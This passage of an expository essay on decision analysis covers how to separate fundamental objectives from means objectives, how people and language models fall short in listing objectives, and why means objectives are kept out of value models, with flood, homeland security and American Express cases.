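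The opposite mistake is to keep asking why for too long. If the analyst asks why the government should minimize loss of life, somebody may say that people need to be alive to live well, which is true but doesn't help in choosing a flood plan. Thompson warns against objectives this broad, and when someone gives one, the analyst should return to the objective before it.

Thompson also requires that a fundamental objective not be a means to another objective. Taken literally, this rule would make people look past survival to further ends, since survival is a means to almost everything else they want. The rule makes sense only if "another objective" means one that belongs in the same decision.

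### The three companion questions

Asking "why?" leads only from means toward ends. Robert Clemen and Terence Reilly's textbook on decision analysis adds three more questions, and *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* reproduces them. Two of the four questions are about causes, so they lead along the means-ends network, while the other two are about parts and wholes and lead along the objectives hierarchy. The flood case includes an example of each.

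| Question | Asked about | Answer | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is that important? | Timely citizen response | Fewer people die | Along the network, toward ends |
| How can this objective be achieved? | Timely citizen response | Better communication | Along the network, toward means |
| What do you mean by that? | Health and safety | Deaths, injuries and illness | Down the hierarchy, toward parts |
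| Of what more general objective is this an aspect? | Loss of life | Health and safety | Up the hierarchy, toward the whole |

When an analyst asks what someone means by safety, the person can easily name a cause of safety, such as "good levees," instead of a part of it. The hierarchy then lists levees beside deaths and injuries, as if people wanted levees for their own sake.

The distinction behind the two pairs predates Keeney's book. In 1967 Manheim and Hall, at MIT, described a "goal fabric" in which some links specify what a general goal means and others show how to accomplish it. Their method allowed goals to overlap and differ in detail, and recorded the relations among them instead of forcing them into a uniform list. They used the fabric to rank alternatives two at a time. Keeney also accepts overlap and differences in detail at the start, but he wants them removed from the fundamental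 objectives before anyone compares alternatives.

An analyst can keep asking "What do you mean by that?" indefinitely. The government could divide deaths into those among the public and those among flood and emergency workers, and then divide the public into children, older people, people with disabilities and everyone else. Each division can help analysts collect data and think of alternatives, but it also lengthens the list of objectives. Keeney and Raiffa proposed a test of importance for such cases, in which the analyst asks the decision maker whether leaving out an objective could change which alternative is best. Marttunen and colleagues suspect that analysts rarely use this test because people find the question very hard to answer in their heads. They suggest two easier ratings, one for how important the objective is in general and one for how much the alternatives differ on it. An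 objective that rates low on both is a candidate for removal.

### The flood case as a network and a hierarchy

Keeney's flood network contains these chains:

provide quality communication → enhance timely citizen response → minimize loss of life

maintain emergency resources → minimize loss of life

maintain emergency resources → minimize property damage

Better communication helps people leave in time, which makes them less likely to drown. Emergency resources serve two ends, because the same boats and crews can rescue people and carry sandbags. Two arrows lead to loss of life, one from citizens' response and one from emergency resources. The integrity of flood control systems would presumably have arrows leading to both loss of life and property damage.

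The hierarchy contains only fundamental objectives and their parts. If the government groups the effects on people together, that branch looks like this:

- Minimize health and safety impacts
  - Minimize loss of life
    - among the public
    - among flood control and emergency workers
  - Minimize injuries
  - Minimize illness

Property damage and environmental effects would form separate branches. Communication, citizens' response and emergency resources do not appear in the hierarchy, even if they take up much of the budget. "Minimize loss of life" appears in both structures and connects them.

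The first drawing is rarely right. An analyst may find that two categories seem related but that nothing on the list connects them, which usually means that an objective is missing. For example, an early warning doesn't help a resident evacuate if they have no car. If the group has listed communication and evacuation but not transport, trying to draw the arrow between them may make somebody notice the omission.

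Asking why an objective matters can also lead in a circle. Residents who trust official warnings leave sooner, a prompt evacuation saves lives, and a flood with few deaths makes residents more inclined to trust the next warning. Specifying when each occurs removes the circle, since trust before this flood affects deaths in this flood, which in turn affect trust before the next one. If every objective in a circle mattered only for the sake of the next, nobody would have a reason to care about any of them. At least one must be a basic reason for caring, as loss of life is here, or lead to one outside the circle.

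Such feedback can matter a great deal. *Research Concept on "Improving Individual and Organizational Decision Making"* (Siebert, 2015) describes a study of the terrorist group Islamic State in which the leaders' and followers' objectives reinforced each other. Siebert and his colleagues could not interview the leaders, so they worked from expert interviews and published speeches. They could not ask the leaders the "why" question, which leaves more room for the analysts' own guesses about the arrows.

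People who agree on the ends may still disagree about whether an arrow belongs in the network. One official expects earlier warnings to speed up evacuation, while another, who remembers two false alarms, expects residents to ignore them. Both want fewer deaths, though without the network the second official might seem not to care about warning people. Records of past floods or a survey can help settle the dispute. If they still disagree, the analyst can keep the arrow, attach a probability to it, and check whether the choice of plan depends on who is right.

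Once analysts have predicted how each alternative would perform, they can use the predictions to look for links between means and ends. Marttunen and colleagues calculate the correlation between the alternatives' scores on two objectives. A strong positive correlation may be a sign that one objective is a means to the other, as reducing the phosphorus that enters a lake is a means to limiting excessive plant growth. But the two objectives may also overlap or share a cause. Badly maintained sewers, for instance, both contaminate groundwater and break more often. The scores are also often experts' predictions, so a correlation may only reproduce a causal belief that the experts already held. A correlation is therefore a good reason to ask "why?" about a pair of objectives, but it is not enough to establish that one is a means to the other.

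Keeney has called building hierarchies "much more art than science." In 1987 Brownlow and Watson asked whether a different approach would have led to a different hierarchy, and thirty years later Marttunen and colleagues considered the question still open.

### Homeland security

The largest hazard problem Keeney applied the procedure to came from the U.S. Department of Homeland Security, which had a yearly budget of more than $50 billion. In 2009 a working group in the department wanted to compare terrorist attacks, transnational crime, natural disasters, pandemics and major industrial accidents so that it could divide money among them sensibly. It needed one set of consequences that applied to all five.

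Thirteen members of the group each filled in a questionnaire with one question per hazard. For the first question, they had to suppose that a major terrorist event had occurred and list the consequences that would matter to the nation and its citizens. The question on crime had a different form because smuggling and illegal immigration are continuing processes. Under the instructions, members were to include anything that might matter to themselves or others, add an item when in doubt, and not repeat items from earlier answers.

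They produced about 350 responses, roughly 27 each. Keeney converted every response into an objective and sorted the objectives into categories in two passes. He then linked the categories by asking which were means to others and which were parts of others. The resulting diagram runs from the responses that could follow an event, through the means objectives, to the fundamental ones.

The fundamental objectives then determined what the department needed to estimate. For each scenario, such as a suicide bombing in a mall or a major hurricane hitting a large city, analysts would need its yearly probability and its possible consequences for each fundamental objective. They would add up the expected consequences of the scenarios to find how serious the hazard was. The department could judge a protective measure by how much it changed those figures.

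The exercise shows that one analyst can organize several hundred loosely worded concerns, but it is weaker evidence that he organized them correctly. Thirteen officials answered for a whole country, and people who had lived through a flood or an industrial accident might have named other concerns. Keeney did the sorting himself, so the result also depends on how he understood the officials' written answers.

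A network can also grow too large to use. Siebert describes a project at a German local newspaper company in which he and his colleagues interviewed the publisher, the chief executive, nine management representatives and ten key employees. They identified 698 distinct objectives and 1,009 relationships among them. They then concentrated on the most important objectives, which reduced the network to 33 objectives and 65 relationships and allowed it to fit on a single page. The managing director was impressed, and the one-page version is surely more useful to a manager than the full network. But someone who wants to know why a particular objective is on the page may have to go back to the full network.

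### From means to alternatives

Once the network is built, people can use it to decide which facts to collect and to form a common picture of the problem. Its most important use is creating alternatives. A group that asks only how to reduce flood deaths may think of higher levees and stop. Asking how to achieve each means objective prompts more specific ideas. For timely citizen response, the group might consider evacuation drills or buses for people without cars. For quality communication, it might consider text messages and warnings in several languages. For emergency resources, it might consider boats stored near the river and heliports, which the analyst set aside earlier but can now list as an alternative.

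In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Siebert and Keeney (2015) tested the general idea in five studies of decisions that mattered personally to the participants. In the first, the internship study, most students overlooked the alternative they later ranked highest. Only 10 percent thought of all three of their eventual favorites, and the options students missed were on average as good as the ones they found.

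In one example from that research, an intern decides halfway through his internship that he wants a permanent job with the company. According to Universität Bayreuth's *Entscheiden ohne Tunnelblick*, a press release about the studies, most students suggested working longer hours, trying harder or taking on responsibility. Few thought of asking the boss what the intern would have to do to be hired. The other suggestions achieve little if the boss doesn't know that the intern wants to stay. In a means-ends network, "make sure the boss knows I am interested" would be a means to "maximize the chance of a job offer," and anyone who had written it down would probably think of talking to the boss.

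The other four studies examined whether objectives help people find alternatives they would otherwise miss. In tests with about 400 more students, those who had their own objectives clearly in mind found twice as many alternatives as those who had not thought about their objectives. In 58 percent of these cases, the range of alternatives found this way was also rated higher afterward. A comprehensive list of objectives with instructions for using it in the search helped most, raising the number of alternatives by 53 percent. Siebert and Keeney concluded that extra time could not replace thinking about objectives.

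These comparisons are much better evidence for Keeney's method than the workshop on evacuating buildings, where everyone went through the same steps. The gain in quality looks smaller than the gain in number, though one good addition can be worth more than ten poor ones. Few people outside an experiment have a comprehensive list to consult. Researchers can prepare one for internships, which thousands of students choose every year, but a government drawing up its first flood plan would have to write its own. The comparisons also concern objectives in general, so they support using objectives as prompts more strongly than they support drawing the arrows between them.

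Experience helps too, and objectives can partly replace it. In a follow-up paper, *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?*, Siebert found that inexperienced students prompted with objectives created slightly better alternatives, on average, than moderately experienced students without prompts. The prompts made up for roughly four semesters of study, and they helped experienced students as well. Siebert attributes part of the improvement to the number of objectives people considered while thinking of alternatives, which fits the idea that each objective starts a separate search.

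Whether people consider the objectives one at a time or together also matters. Butler, Scherer and Reiter-Palmon (2003), in *Effects of Solution Elicitation Aids and Need for Cognition*, gave 120 undergraduates the story of a lawyer who turned down her supervisor's advances and then received worse assignments, and asked them to write down as many solutions as they could. One group saw two conflicting objectives in succession, another saw both at once, and a third saw none. The group that saw the objectives in succession produced the most solutions, the most different kinds of solution, and the most solutions likely to achieve both objectives. However, that group was asked for solutions twice, once for each objective, so some of its advantage may come from the second attempt.

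Seeing both objectives at once may still produce a larger share of good solutions. Objectives helped most among students who did not particularly enjoy hard thinking, perhaps because those who did were already looking at the problem from several sides.

Siebert's advice combines the two approaches. In *How to become your own decision architect and make better career decisions*, he recommends looking first for alternatives that are very good on one objective, then on two, and finally for some that are good on as many as possible. When his car broke down, he searched only for another car and compared dozens of them. He later thought that if he had listed environmental friendliness as an objective, he would easily have thought of public transportation. An idea found by looking at one objective may do badly on the others. Public transportation, for example, may not run where or when someone works.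 This does little harm during the search, because the decision maker can use the full set of fundamental objectives to weed out such ideas afterward.

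## How well people and language models identify fundamental objectives

Decision makers need to identify all of their objectives before they can use the full set to weed out bad ideas. But when researchers ask people to list their objectives for a decision that matters to them, the lists usually contain only about half of the objectives that the same people later call relevant.

### Listing and recognizing

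*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three studies that used much the same procedure. Students wrote down every objective they considered relevant to a decision, then checked the ones that applied to them on a master list of about thirty. They then matched the checked objectives to their own lists, which showed how many they had thought of unaided and how many they had only recognized.

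| Decision | Students | Checked on master list | Thought of unaided | Only recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA program | 62 | 13.6 of 28 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an MBA program (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 of 31 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 of 29 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Students often failed to list objectives that they themselves considered important. In the first study, 71 percent had missed at least one of their five most important objectives, and 10 percent had missed the most important one. The figures were 79 and 35 percent for the executive students, who ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had come up with themselves. The internship students were choosing an internship at the time and had a week to think about their lists. On a scale from 1 to 9, they gave an average importance of 7.4 to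 the objectives they had listed and 6.8 to those they had only recognized.

If anything, the matching made the students' lists look more complete than they were. One student, for example, counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for making good networking contacts.

Keeney found similar gaps at Seagate Software, which the disk drive maker Seagate Technology had formed from about a dozen acquired firms. He interviewed twelve executives for about an hour each, asked about subjects they had barely covered, and sent each a written list to correct. Together they named 39 specific objectives. The average executive named 14, or 36 percent, and only one named more than half. The executives agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted, but they did not each go through it and check items as the students had, so the 36 percent is less precise than the students'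 figures.

None of this shows how well people separate fundamental objectives from means. Bond and colleagues deliberately counted both together, because an objective such as "increase my knowledge" may be a means to a higher salary for one student and fundamental for another.

In the Seagate interviews, the twelve executives seem to have thought of means more readily than ends. Keeney sorted the objectives into eight categories. Three covered what the company needed from its parent, its employees and its business units, and five covered what it would do for customers, employees, shareholders, society and Seagate itself. What a company needs from its staff is mostly a means to what it does for others. The executives mentioned the first three categories 31 times out of a possible 36, and the other five 31 times out of a possible 60. All twelve talked about creating the best software organization,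 six about value to customers, and one about society. The evidence is thin, though, because the category that everyone mentioned was also the one with the most specific objectives in it.

### Too narrow or too shallow

*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) examines two explanations for these gaps. People may think too narrowly, concentrating on one kind of objective. Or they may think too shallowly and miss objectives even within the kinds they consider.

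The researchers began by asking 94 students why they had missed some objectives for buying a poster, after the students had listed their own and then seen a master list of 36. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49 percent described thinking that was too narrow and 36 percent thinking that was too shallow. However, the researchers assumed in their question that the students had missed something, and people are often poor at explaining their own lapses.

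The researchers also reanalyzed the 2008 data. They divided the master list for the MBA decision into four categories and ranked the categories for each student by how many objectives the student had thought of in each. Students thought of an average of 2.60 objectives in their top-ranked category and 0.58 in their lowest-ranked. If categories made no difference, the expected averages would be 1.84 and 1.36.

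Chance alone could produce almost all of this pattern, even though it looks like narrow thinking, because a random list will also include more objectives from some categories than from others. Suppose a student has 14 relevant objectives, in categories of four, four, three and three, and lists six of them at random. On average, the category with the most listed objectives will contain 2.48 of the six, and the category with the fewest will contain 0.57.

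In one experiment, twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic listed 7.25 objectives on average. They then turned to a page with five headings, such as "personal objectives after graduating," and added another 4.5. The headings may have helped them think more broadly, but some of the increase may have come from having a second chance to think.

In the next experiment, 158 MBA students listed their objectives for choosing a program only once. Those who received headings from the start listed 12.7 objectives on average, compared with 9.2 for those who received a blank page. But when they saw the master list, students in both groups recognized an average of 7.9 objectives they had missed. The headings seem to have made the lists longer and more specific without making them more complete.

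A third group received four sample objectives, and these students missed an average of 10.8 objectives. Memory researchers have found a similar effect, in which seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. The samples were school reputation, school ranking, faculty reputation and the quality of the core marketing course, which may also have kept the students thinking about academic standing.

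The largest experiment, on depth, involved 295 MBA students who had recently chosen an internship or were about to. They listed 6.39 objectives on average, and each student then received one of six prompts to try again.

| Prompt | Objectives added on average |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you have missed | 0.55 |
| Most people list less than half at first; add any more you can | 2.77 |
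| Same message; add at least three | 3.08 |
| Same message; add at least six | 3.90 |
| Same message; add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Same message, with four category headings | 3.56 |

Students added very few objectives when they were only asked to review their lists, and five times as many when they were also told that their lists were probably incomplete and that most people could add more. Showing them category headings added less than one further objective, a difference that could be due to chance. These results support shallow thinking more strongly than narrow thinking as the reason people miss objectives, at least for people who already know roughly what a decision involves.

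Students who were asked for nine more objectives and added any reached about 12 in total. Accounts of the study differ on the length of the master list and the average number of objectives students chose from it as relevant. The 2010 paper describes a list of 29. Keeney gave the length as 32 in 2021, with an average of 20.1 chosen, and elsewhere as 34, with an average of 19.6. By either average, these students still missed roughly two fifths of the relevant objectives, even with the strongest prompt.

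Where people start may also matter. León (1999), in *Value-Focused Thinking versus Alternative-Focused Thinking*, had two groups build a structure of objectives for the same decision, one starting from values and the other from alternatives. According to Bond and colleagues, starting from values produced a more inclusive picture of the decision. This makes sense because a person comparing three cars is likely to notice how they differ and overlook what they have in common. But a more inclusive structure may also contain more means objectives, which still need to be separated from the fundamental ones.

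Selart and Johansen, in *Understanding the Role of Value-Focused Thinking in Idea Management*, found that employees who used value-focused thinking produced fewer ideas than those who used alternative-focused thinking. This conflicts with Siebert and Keeney's experiments, in which students who had their objectives in mind found more alternatives. One possible reason for the difference is that the students were making personal decisions and knew the objectives were their own.

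### Does the master list create the concern?

Every figure for missed objectives depends on which objectives people checked on a list, so these figures may overstate how many they had forgotten. A student who reads "allows me to meet interesting people" may check it because it sounds nice, without ever having cared about it in an internship. In that case the list has suggested a new objective rather than reminded the student of a forgotten one.

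Bond and colleagues also considered whether students had checked extra items to look thorough. They thought this unlikely because the answers were anonymous. They had also included a bogus objective, mentoring other employees, in the list that the internship students rated for importance. Nobody had mentioned it beforehand, and its average rating was 2.9, compared with 6.8 for recognized objectives. So the students did not rate everything they were shown as important. But this does not prove that the recognized objectives had mattered to them earlier, since people can also give a high rating to a concern they acquired a few days ago.

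The number of objectives people appear to have also depends on how readily they check items on a list. When students considered the choice of an MBA program, those in the 2008 study checked 13.6 of 28 listed objectives on average, and those in the 2010 study checked 18.0 of 28. The two studies used different students, but it is unlikely that one group cared about so many more things than the other.

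The best reply to the objection comes from the internship students who were challenged to add more objectives. They had not yet seen a master list, so nobody had suggested the objectives they added, and they rated these about as highly as their original ones (7.23 and 7.28). In his 2021 article, Keeney attributes the 7.23 to objectives chosen from the master list, but in the 2010 paper it is the rating for objectives students added themselves. However, students were told during the challenge that the objectives people miss are just as important as those they list, which may have raised the ratings.

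So people could find at least some of the missing objectives without being shown them. The objection may still apply to the rest, which students recognized only on the master list. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) gives some reason to take it seriously. People in that experiment spent up to ten minutes discussing a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a control group read fixed considerations that the same models had generated. The conversations temporarily shifted people's reported priorities toward personal concerns. If such short conversations can do that, reading thirty suggested objectives might have some effect too.

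Researchers could test whether students already cared about the objectives they failed to write down by asking them to make choices before showing them the list. They could offer each student pairs of internships that differ only on one of those objectives. A student who consistently preferred the internship that did better on that objective, and would give up some pay to get it, must have cared about the objective already.

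It may not matter much to the decision maker when a concern began. If a student reads that an internship could help her find out whether she likes the field, and still wants this after thinking it over, she has a good reason to include it in her list of objectives. Where a concern came from matters more when whoever suggested it has a stake in the result, as a company would if it gave applicants a list of what to look for in an employer.

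### Language models

A language model can produce a master list for almost any decision in seconds. Simon and Siebert (2025), in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, tested how good such lists are, using six published studies in which decision analysts had developed objectives for an organization or a public policy. The studies covered evacuating large buildings, assessing junior soldiers, military energy use, cybersecurity, automated driving and early drug development.

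For each subject, the two researchers wrote a simple prompt and a detailed one. The simple prompt asked for a set of objectives in a sentence or two, as a layperson might. The detailed prompt also defined Keeney's nine properties, explained the difference between fundamental and means objectives, and told the model to give only fundamental ones. Both researchers rated each of the twelve resulting sets on the nine properties, from 1 to 7, and at least one author of each original study reviewed the ratings.

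The study used GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2, but GPT-4o Mini produced every set of objectives rated in the paper. The other three models received some of the same prompts as a check and gave broadly similar results, except that Gemini's lists were shorter.

The ratings were high for properties that a single objective can have by itself, such as being understandable, but much lower for properties that depend on how the objectives fit together. Eleven of the twelve sets were ungrouped lists of 20 objectives. The twelfth, from the detailed prompt on automated driving, had 15.

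The table gives the median rating across the twelve sets. It also shows how the ratings for two subjects changed when Simon and Siebert improved the detailed prompt in two ways at once.

| Property | Median, twelve sets | Cybersecurity, before and after | Drug development, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 6.25 | 5 → 6.5 | 6.5 → 6 |
| Controllable | 5 | 4.5 → 5.5 | 5.5 → 6 |
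| Measurable | 5 | 4 → 5 | 6 → 6 |
| Operational | 5 | 4 → 5 | 6 → 6 |
| Essential | 3 | 2.5 → 5.5 | 4 → 5.5 |
| Nonredundant | 3 | 2 → 5 | 2.5 → 5 |
| Complete | 2.75 | 3 → 4 | 5 → 4.5 |
| Decomposable | 2.75 | 1.5 → 4.5 | 3 → 4.5 |
| Concise | 2 | 2 → 4.5 | 2 → 5 |

Means objectives caused many of the low ratings. For automated driving, the model proposed minimizing response time, which matters because it reduces accidents. It also left out speed and comfort, and for evacuating buildings it left out the risks to rescuers. Detailed prompts that told the model to avoid means objectives barely helped. Of their 54 ratings, 15 were higher than those for the simple prompts, mostly by half a point, and six were lower.

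One of the two improvements was to add Keeney's advice on finding objectives, such as imagining an ideal alternative. The other was to criticize the model's first list and ask for a revision. Each helped a little, and together they reduced both lists to six objectives and removed several of the means, though completeness hardly changed. Only someone trained in decision analysis could have written the criticism, so the gain does not show that the model could have sorted the objectives alone. Each rating also comes from a single list, and the model might have given a different list if asked again.

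Keeney said of the two lists for evacuating buildings that "both lists are better than most individuals could create," but added that neither was suitable for a proper analysis, because only fundamental objectives should be used to evaluate alternatives explicitly. His comparison with ordinary people is plausible given how much the students left out, but the study did not test it, since nobody rated laypeople's lists on the same scale.

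Even experts find it difficult to separate fundamental objectives from means objectives. Simon and Siebert worked through the military energy case to show how people and a model could cooperate. One of the six objectives they ended with was to minimize the vulnerability of supply and logistics, which they acknowledged is, for the military as a whole, a means to mission capability and the safety of personnel. Their procedure has people write their own list before they consult the model, so that its suggestions do not anchor them. The MBA students did worse after seeing four examples, which is a good reason to follow that order.

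INFORMS, the professional society that publishes the journal, quoted the researchers in its press release *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025) as concluding that AI "cannot yet distinguish what truly matters." Ratings of one small model don't support so broad a conclusion, and newer models have since replaced all four that the researchers used.

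Abbas, Hupman and Monger (2026), in *Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models and Human Inputs*, propose a framework for judging what people and language models contribute to a decision, with two benchmark cases. *LAMDA* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn a written account of a decision into an influence diagram, which shows how choices, uncertainties and values depend on one another. On a new set of decision problems, the system made better decisions than language models working without it. This task resembles drawing a means-ends network, but a model could draw every arrow correctly and still score a means objective as if it were a fundamental one.

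Running the original twelve prompts through a current model would be a quick way to check whether the problem persists. Prompts on new subjects would be a better test, because a current model may have learned the analysts' answers from the published studies. GPT-4o Mini may already have done so, since its most complete lists were for military energy use, where the analysts had taken their objectives from public documents.

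## Why means objectives are kept out of the value model

A list that mixes means with fundamental objectives can help people think of alternatives, but using the whole list to score those alternatives causes problems. In his column on the oil pipeline, *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney warns against evaluating means objectives alongside fundamental ones because this counts the same consequence twice.

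### The double-counting argument

Suppose x is a fundamental objective and m is a means to it. The argument for leaving m out of the value model has three premises:

1. The decision maker cares about m only because it affects x.
2. The value model already scores x, and the forecast of x for each alternative includes everything that m contributes to it.
3. If the decision maker has no reason to prefer one of two alternatives, they should get the same score.

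If two alternatives have the same forecast for x and differ only in m, the decision maker has no reason to prefer either, because m matters only through x and the forecast already includes its effect. But any model that gives m a positive weight will score the alternative with more m higher, so the weight of m has to be zero.

Suppose a city has two equally costly plans for cleaning its air. Plan A fits cleaner engines to long-distance trucks, which emit most of their exhaust on empty highways. Plan B replaces old buses that idle outside schools and hospitals. The city wants to lower emissions only to improve health. Emissions and health are each scored from 0, meaning no improvement over today, to 1, meaning the most improvement that either plan achieves.

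| Plan | Illness avoided | Emissions cut | Score on illness alone | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 |

Plan B prevents twice as much illness for the same money, yet with equal weights plan A scores higher, 0.75 to 0.625. Plan A gets credit for all the exhaust it removes, including exhaust that hardly anybody would have breathed. It scores higher at any emissions weight above 0.4, so the mistake doesn't depend on equal weights. Designers can have a similar problem when they reward an AI system for intermediate steps as well as for the final result.

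Double counting can distort a decision even when a means and its end always move together. Suppose a city cares about illness and cost, and every plan scores the same on emissions as on illness. Plan C scores 1 on illness and emissions and 0 on cost. Plan D is much cheaper, scoring 0.4 on illness and emissions and 1 on cost. If the city weights illness and cost equally, D wins by 0.7 to 0.5. If it adds emissions and weights all three equally, C wins by 0.67 to 0.6. Adding emissions raised the weight on health from one half to two thirds, although nobody decided that health was worth more money.

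The city could correct this by giving illness and emissions a quarter of the weight each, but that would not help with plans A and B, because they reduce emissions and illness in different proportions.

Keeney and von Winterfeldt (2012), in *Practical Value Models*, separate the value model from the consequence model, which combines facts and uncertainties to predict what each alternative would lead to. Emissions belong in the consequence model. City officials may think it safer to score both emissions and illness, because they can measure emissions precisely but can only estimate illness. If the emissions figures contain information missing from the illness forecast, the analyst should use them to improve the forecast.

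The best forecast may be a weighted sum of the old forecast and the emissions figure, which would look just like a value model that includes a means objective. But the analyst would have to get those weights from data on what predicts illness, because asking residents how much they care about emissions would give the wrong numbers.

### Means objectives and the additive form

Means objectives often fail the coin-flip test for an additive value model, because one means may be useless without another. Suppose the flood planners leave out loss of life and instead score two means of reducing it, early warnings and transport for residents without cars. These residents escape only if they have both.

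In one gamble, heads provides warnings and transport, and tails provides neither. In the other, heads provides only warnings, and tails provides only transport. Warnings and transport each have a 50 percent chance in both gambles, so an additive model must score the gambles equally. But the residents escape half the time under the first gamble and never under the second. If the planners score loss of life instead, the value model no longer has to account for how warnings and transport work together, because the forecast does.

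Scoring a means alongside the end it serves causes a different problem. To weight emissions, an analyst has to ask residents how much money a cut in emissions is worth if illness stays the same. If residents care about emissions only because of their effect on health, the correct answer is nothing. Most people will probably find it hard to imagine cleaner air without better health, so they will name a sum that includes the value of the health improvement they expect. They may name a much larger sum when many people are ill than when hardly anyone is. Their tradeoff between emissions and money then depends on the level of illness, which an additive model does not allow.

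Keeney (1981), in *Analysis of Preference Dependencies among Objectives*, recommends first finding out why preferences on one objective depend on another, then dividing the attributes into components or replacing them with a set whose members depend less on one another. In his 1992 book, he argues that when the independence conditions fail, it is usually because the list has left out a fundamental objective or somebody has treated a means objective as fundamental.

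Keeney's 1981 advice is good for an analyst who might otherwise use a more complicated formula and leave a faulty list of objectives unchanged. But fundamental objectives can also depend on each other. Most people value an extra year of life more in good health than in constant pain, and this can be true even if neither long life nor good health is a means to the other. An analyst can follow Keeney's advice in this case by replacing both objectives with a measure of healthy years.

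Keeney has also argued that the additive form is appropriate once the fundamental objectives are complete and do not overlap. That seems too strong, since length of life and health do not overlap in the sense that matters for double counting, yet the additive form may not suit them. Keeney and von Winterfeldt are more cautious, treating additivity as a practical question that depends on the decision and the model's purpose, and accepting approximations that are good enough.

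It is also easy to confuse dependence between preferences with correlation between facts. Pipeline deaths and injuries are correlated because both rise with the number of accidents, but a company can still place the same value on preventing an injury no matter how many people die.

### When a means can stand in the model

The double-counting argument fails if the model does not score the end, or if people have other reasons to care about the means. In Keeney's example, an environmental agency wants to secure the future of a large mammal, such as the bear, in a remote area. Its possible objectives are to minimize cost, measured in euros; to maintain good bear habitat, measured in hectares five years from now; and to maximize the bear population, measured by the increase in the number of bears over the same period. Which of these objectives belong in the value model depends on the alternatives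 and on what else lives in the habitat.

If every alternative works by maintaining habitat, the agency can score cost and habitat and leave out the number of bears. It then has to consider how many bears the land would support when it decides what a hectare is worth. If the first 1,000 hectares would add twenty bears and the next 1,000 only five, the second thousand should be worth much less. An agency that measures success only in hectares also relies on more habitat leading to more bears, which could stop being true if poachers moved in.

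Other alternatives might help the bears directly, for instance by limiting their contact with people. Scoring habitat alone would give these alternatives no credit, and scoring both habitat and bears would count some of the bears twice. The agency should therefore score cost and the number of bears, and leave out habitat.

The land may also be home to smaller animals, birds and plants that people want to protect. In that case all three objectives can go into the model, with hectares representing only the other species. Keeney cautions that the agency must not value habitat more highly because it also supports bears. An analyst could check this by asking officials what they would pay for 1,000 more hectares if the number of bears stayed the same. The question is hard to answer because people naturally picture more bears in a larger forest. Renaming the habitat objective "protect other species"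 would make officials less likely to count the bears twice.

American Express had a more complicated version of this problem in the mid-1990s. It issued charge cards, which customers pay off in full each month, and credit cards, which let them borrow. Its market share had fallen every year for more than ten years, mainly because of the growth of Visa and MasterCard. The company used models to estimate how much profit each prospective customer would bring, and now wanted to consider market share too.

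Keeney and the executives treated market share as fundamental, although it looks like a typical means objective. In the network Keeney drew from interviews at the company, new members increased spending on charge cards, which increased market share, which increased short-term profit. The model had four fundamental objectives: short-term profit, cash flow, the company's share of charge card spending, and its share of credit card lending. Keeney and the executives avoided double counting by dividing the consequences among these objectives.

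| Objective | Consequences it covers |
|---|---|
| Short-term profit | Profit from card use over three years, assuming that investments and agreements with merchants stay as they are |
| Cash flow | Investment opportunities, shareholders' reactions and their effect on long-term profit |
| The two market shares | Agreements with merchants, the stock price, the company's image and their effect on long-term profit |

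A company with more cardholders can usually negotiate with merchants for a slightly higher percentage of each sale, which raises profit even within the three years. The executives counted that gain under market share and left it out of short-term profit. The model did not measure profit after three years directly, so market share and cash flow could each represent a separate effect on it.

To decide what market share was worth, the executives then compared a profit of $6 billion and a charge card share of 20 percent with a higher profit and a share of 12 percent. All but one found the two equally good when the higher profit was between $8 billion and $10 billion. The other executive named $7 billion, and the group settled on $9 billion. Together with two similar comparisons and the utility functions the group agreed on, this answer implies weights of about 0.63 for short-term profit, 0.20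 for charge card share, 0.12 for credit card share and 0.05 for cash flow.

It is hard to know whether the executives kept the consequences separate while they answered. They had to imagine a larger market share without the extra profit from card use that normally comes with it. They valued gains in charge card share most around 17 percent, the company's share at the time, because a gain there would turn a long decline into growth. In their utility function, going from 16.75 to 17.25 percent was worth almost three times as much as going from 15 to 15.5 percent. This makes sense if investors and merchants react to a turnaround, but some executives may simply have wanted the decline to end.

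The company first applied the model to more than 50 million prospective customers and began to pursue people who would use their cards more but were also riskier. In the first half of 1997, its share of the U.S. card market rose from 18.31 to 18.90 percent. By the executives' own tradeoffs, this increase was worth the same as an additional $447 million in profit. The increase suggests the company got what it aimed for, though other changes in the business may have contributed. Whether the executives gave market share the right weight depends on how much long-term profit it later brought.

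### What people do when a concern appears twice

Experiments suggest that when two objectives reflect the same concern, people don't reduce the weight on each enough to offset the double counting.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight the attributes in trees with three objectives. Some trees had one attribute for each objective, and others divided the same objectives into four, five or six attributes. In a choice between jobs, for example, "job security" might become "stability of the firm" and "personal job security." Splitting job security does not make it more important, so its two parts together should get the same weight as the undivided attribute. But people gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of the trees.

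The effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from people's judgments of whole alternatives. Weber and colleagues attribute the bias to salience, meaning that people notice an objective more and think of it more easily when the tree shows it in detail.

Splitting an objective into parts is not double counting if the parts can vary separately, as when a stable firm still fires people. But if people give a concern too much weight because it is legitimately listed as two objectives, they will probably also overweight it when one of the two is a means. In a 1987 pollution-control experiment by Fischer and colleagues, people gave too much weight to emissions compared with illness.

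The bias is also hard to get rid of. In *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) reviewed five experiments on splitting. All five showed differences between the weights of split and unsplit objectives, and in some the bias appeared even though the researchers had told people to avoid it.

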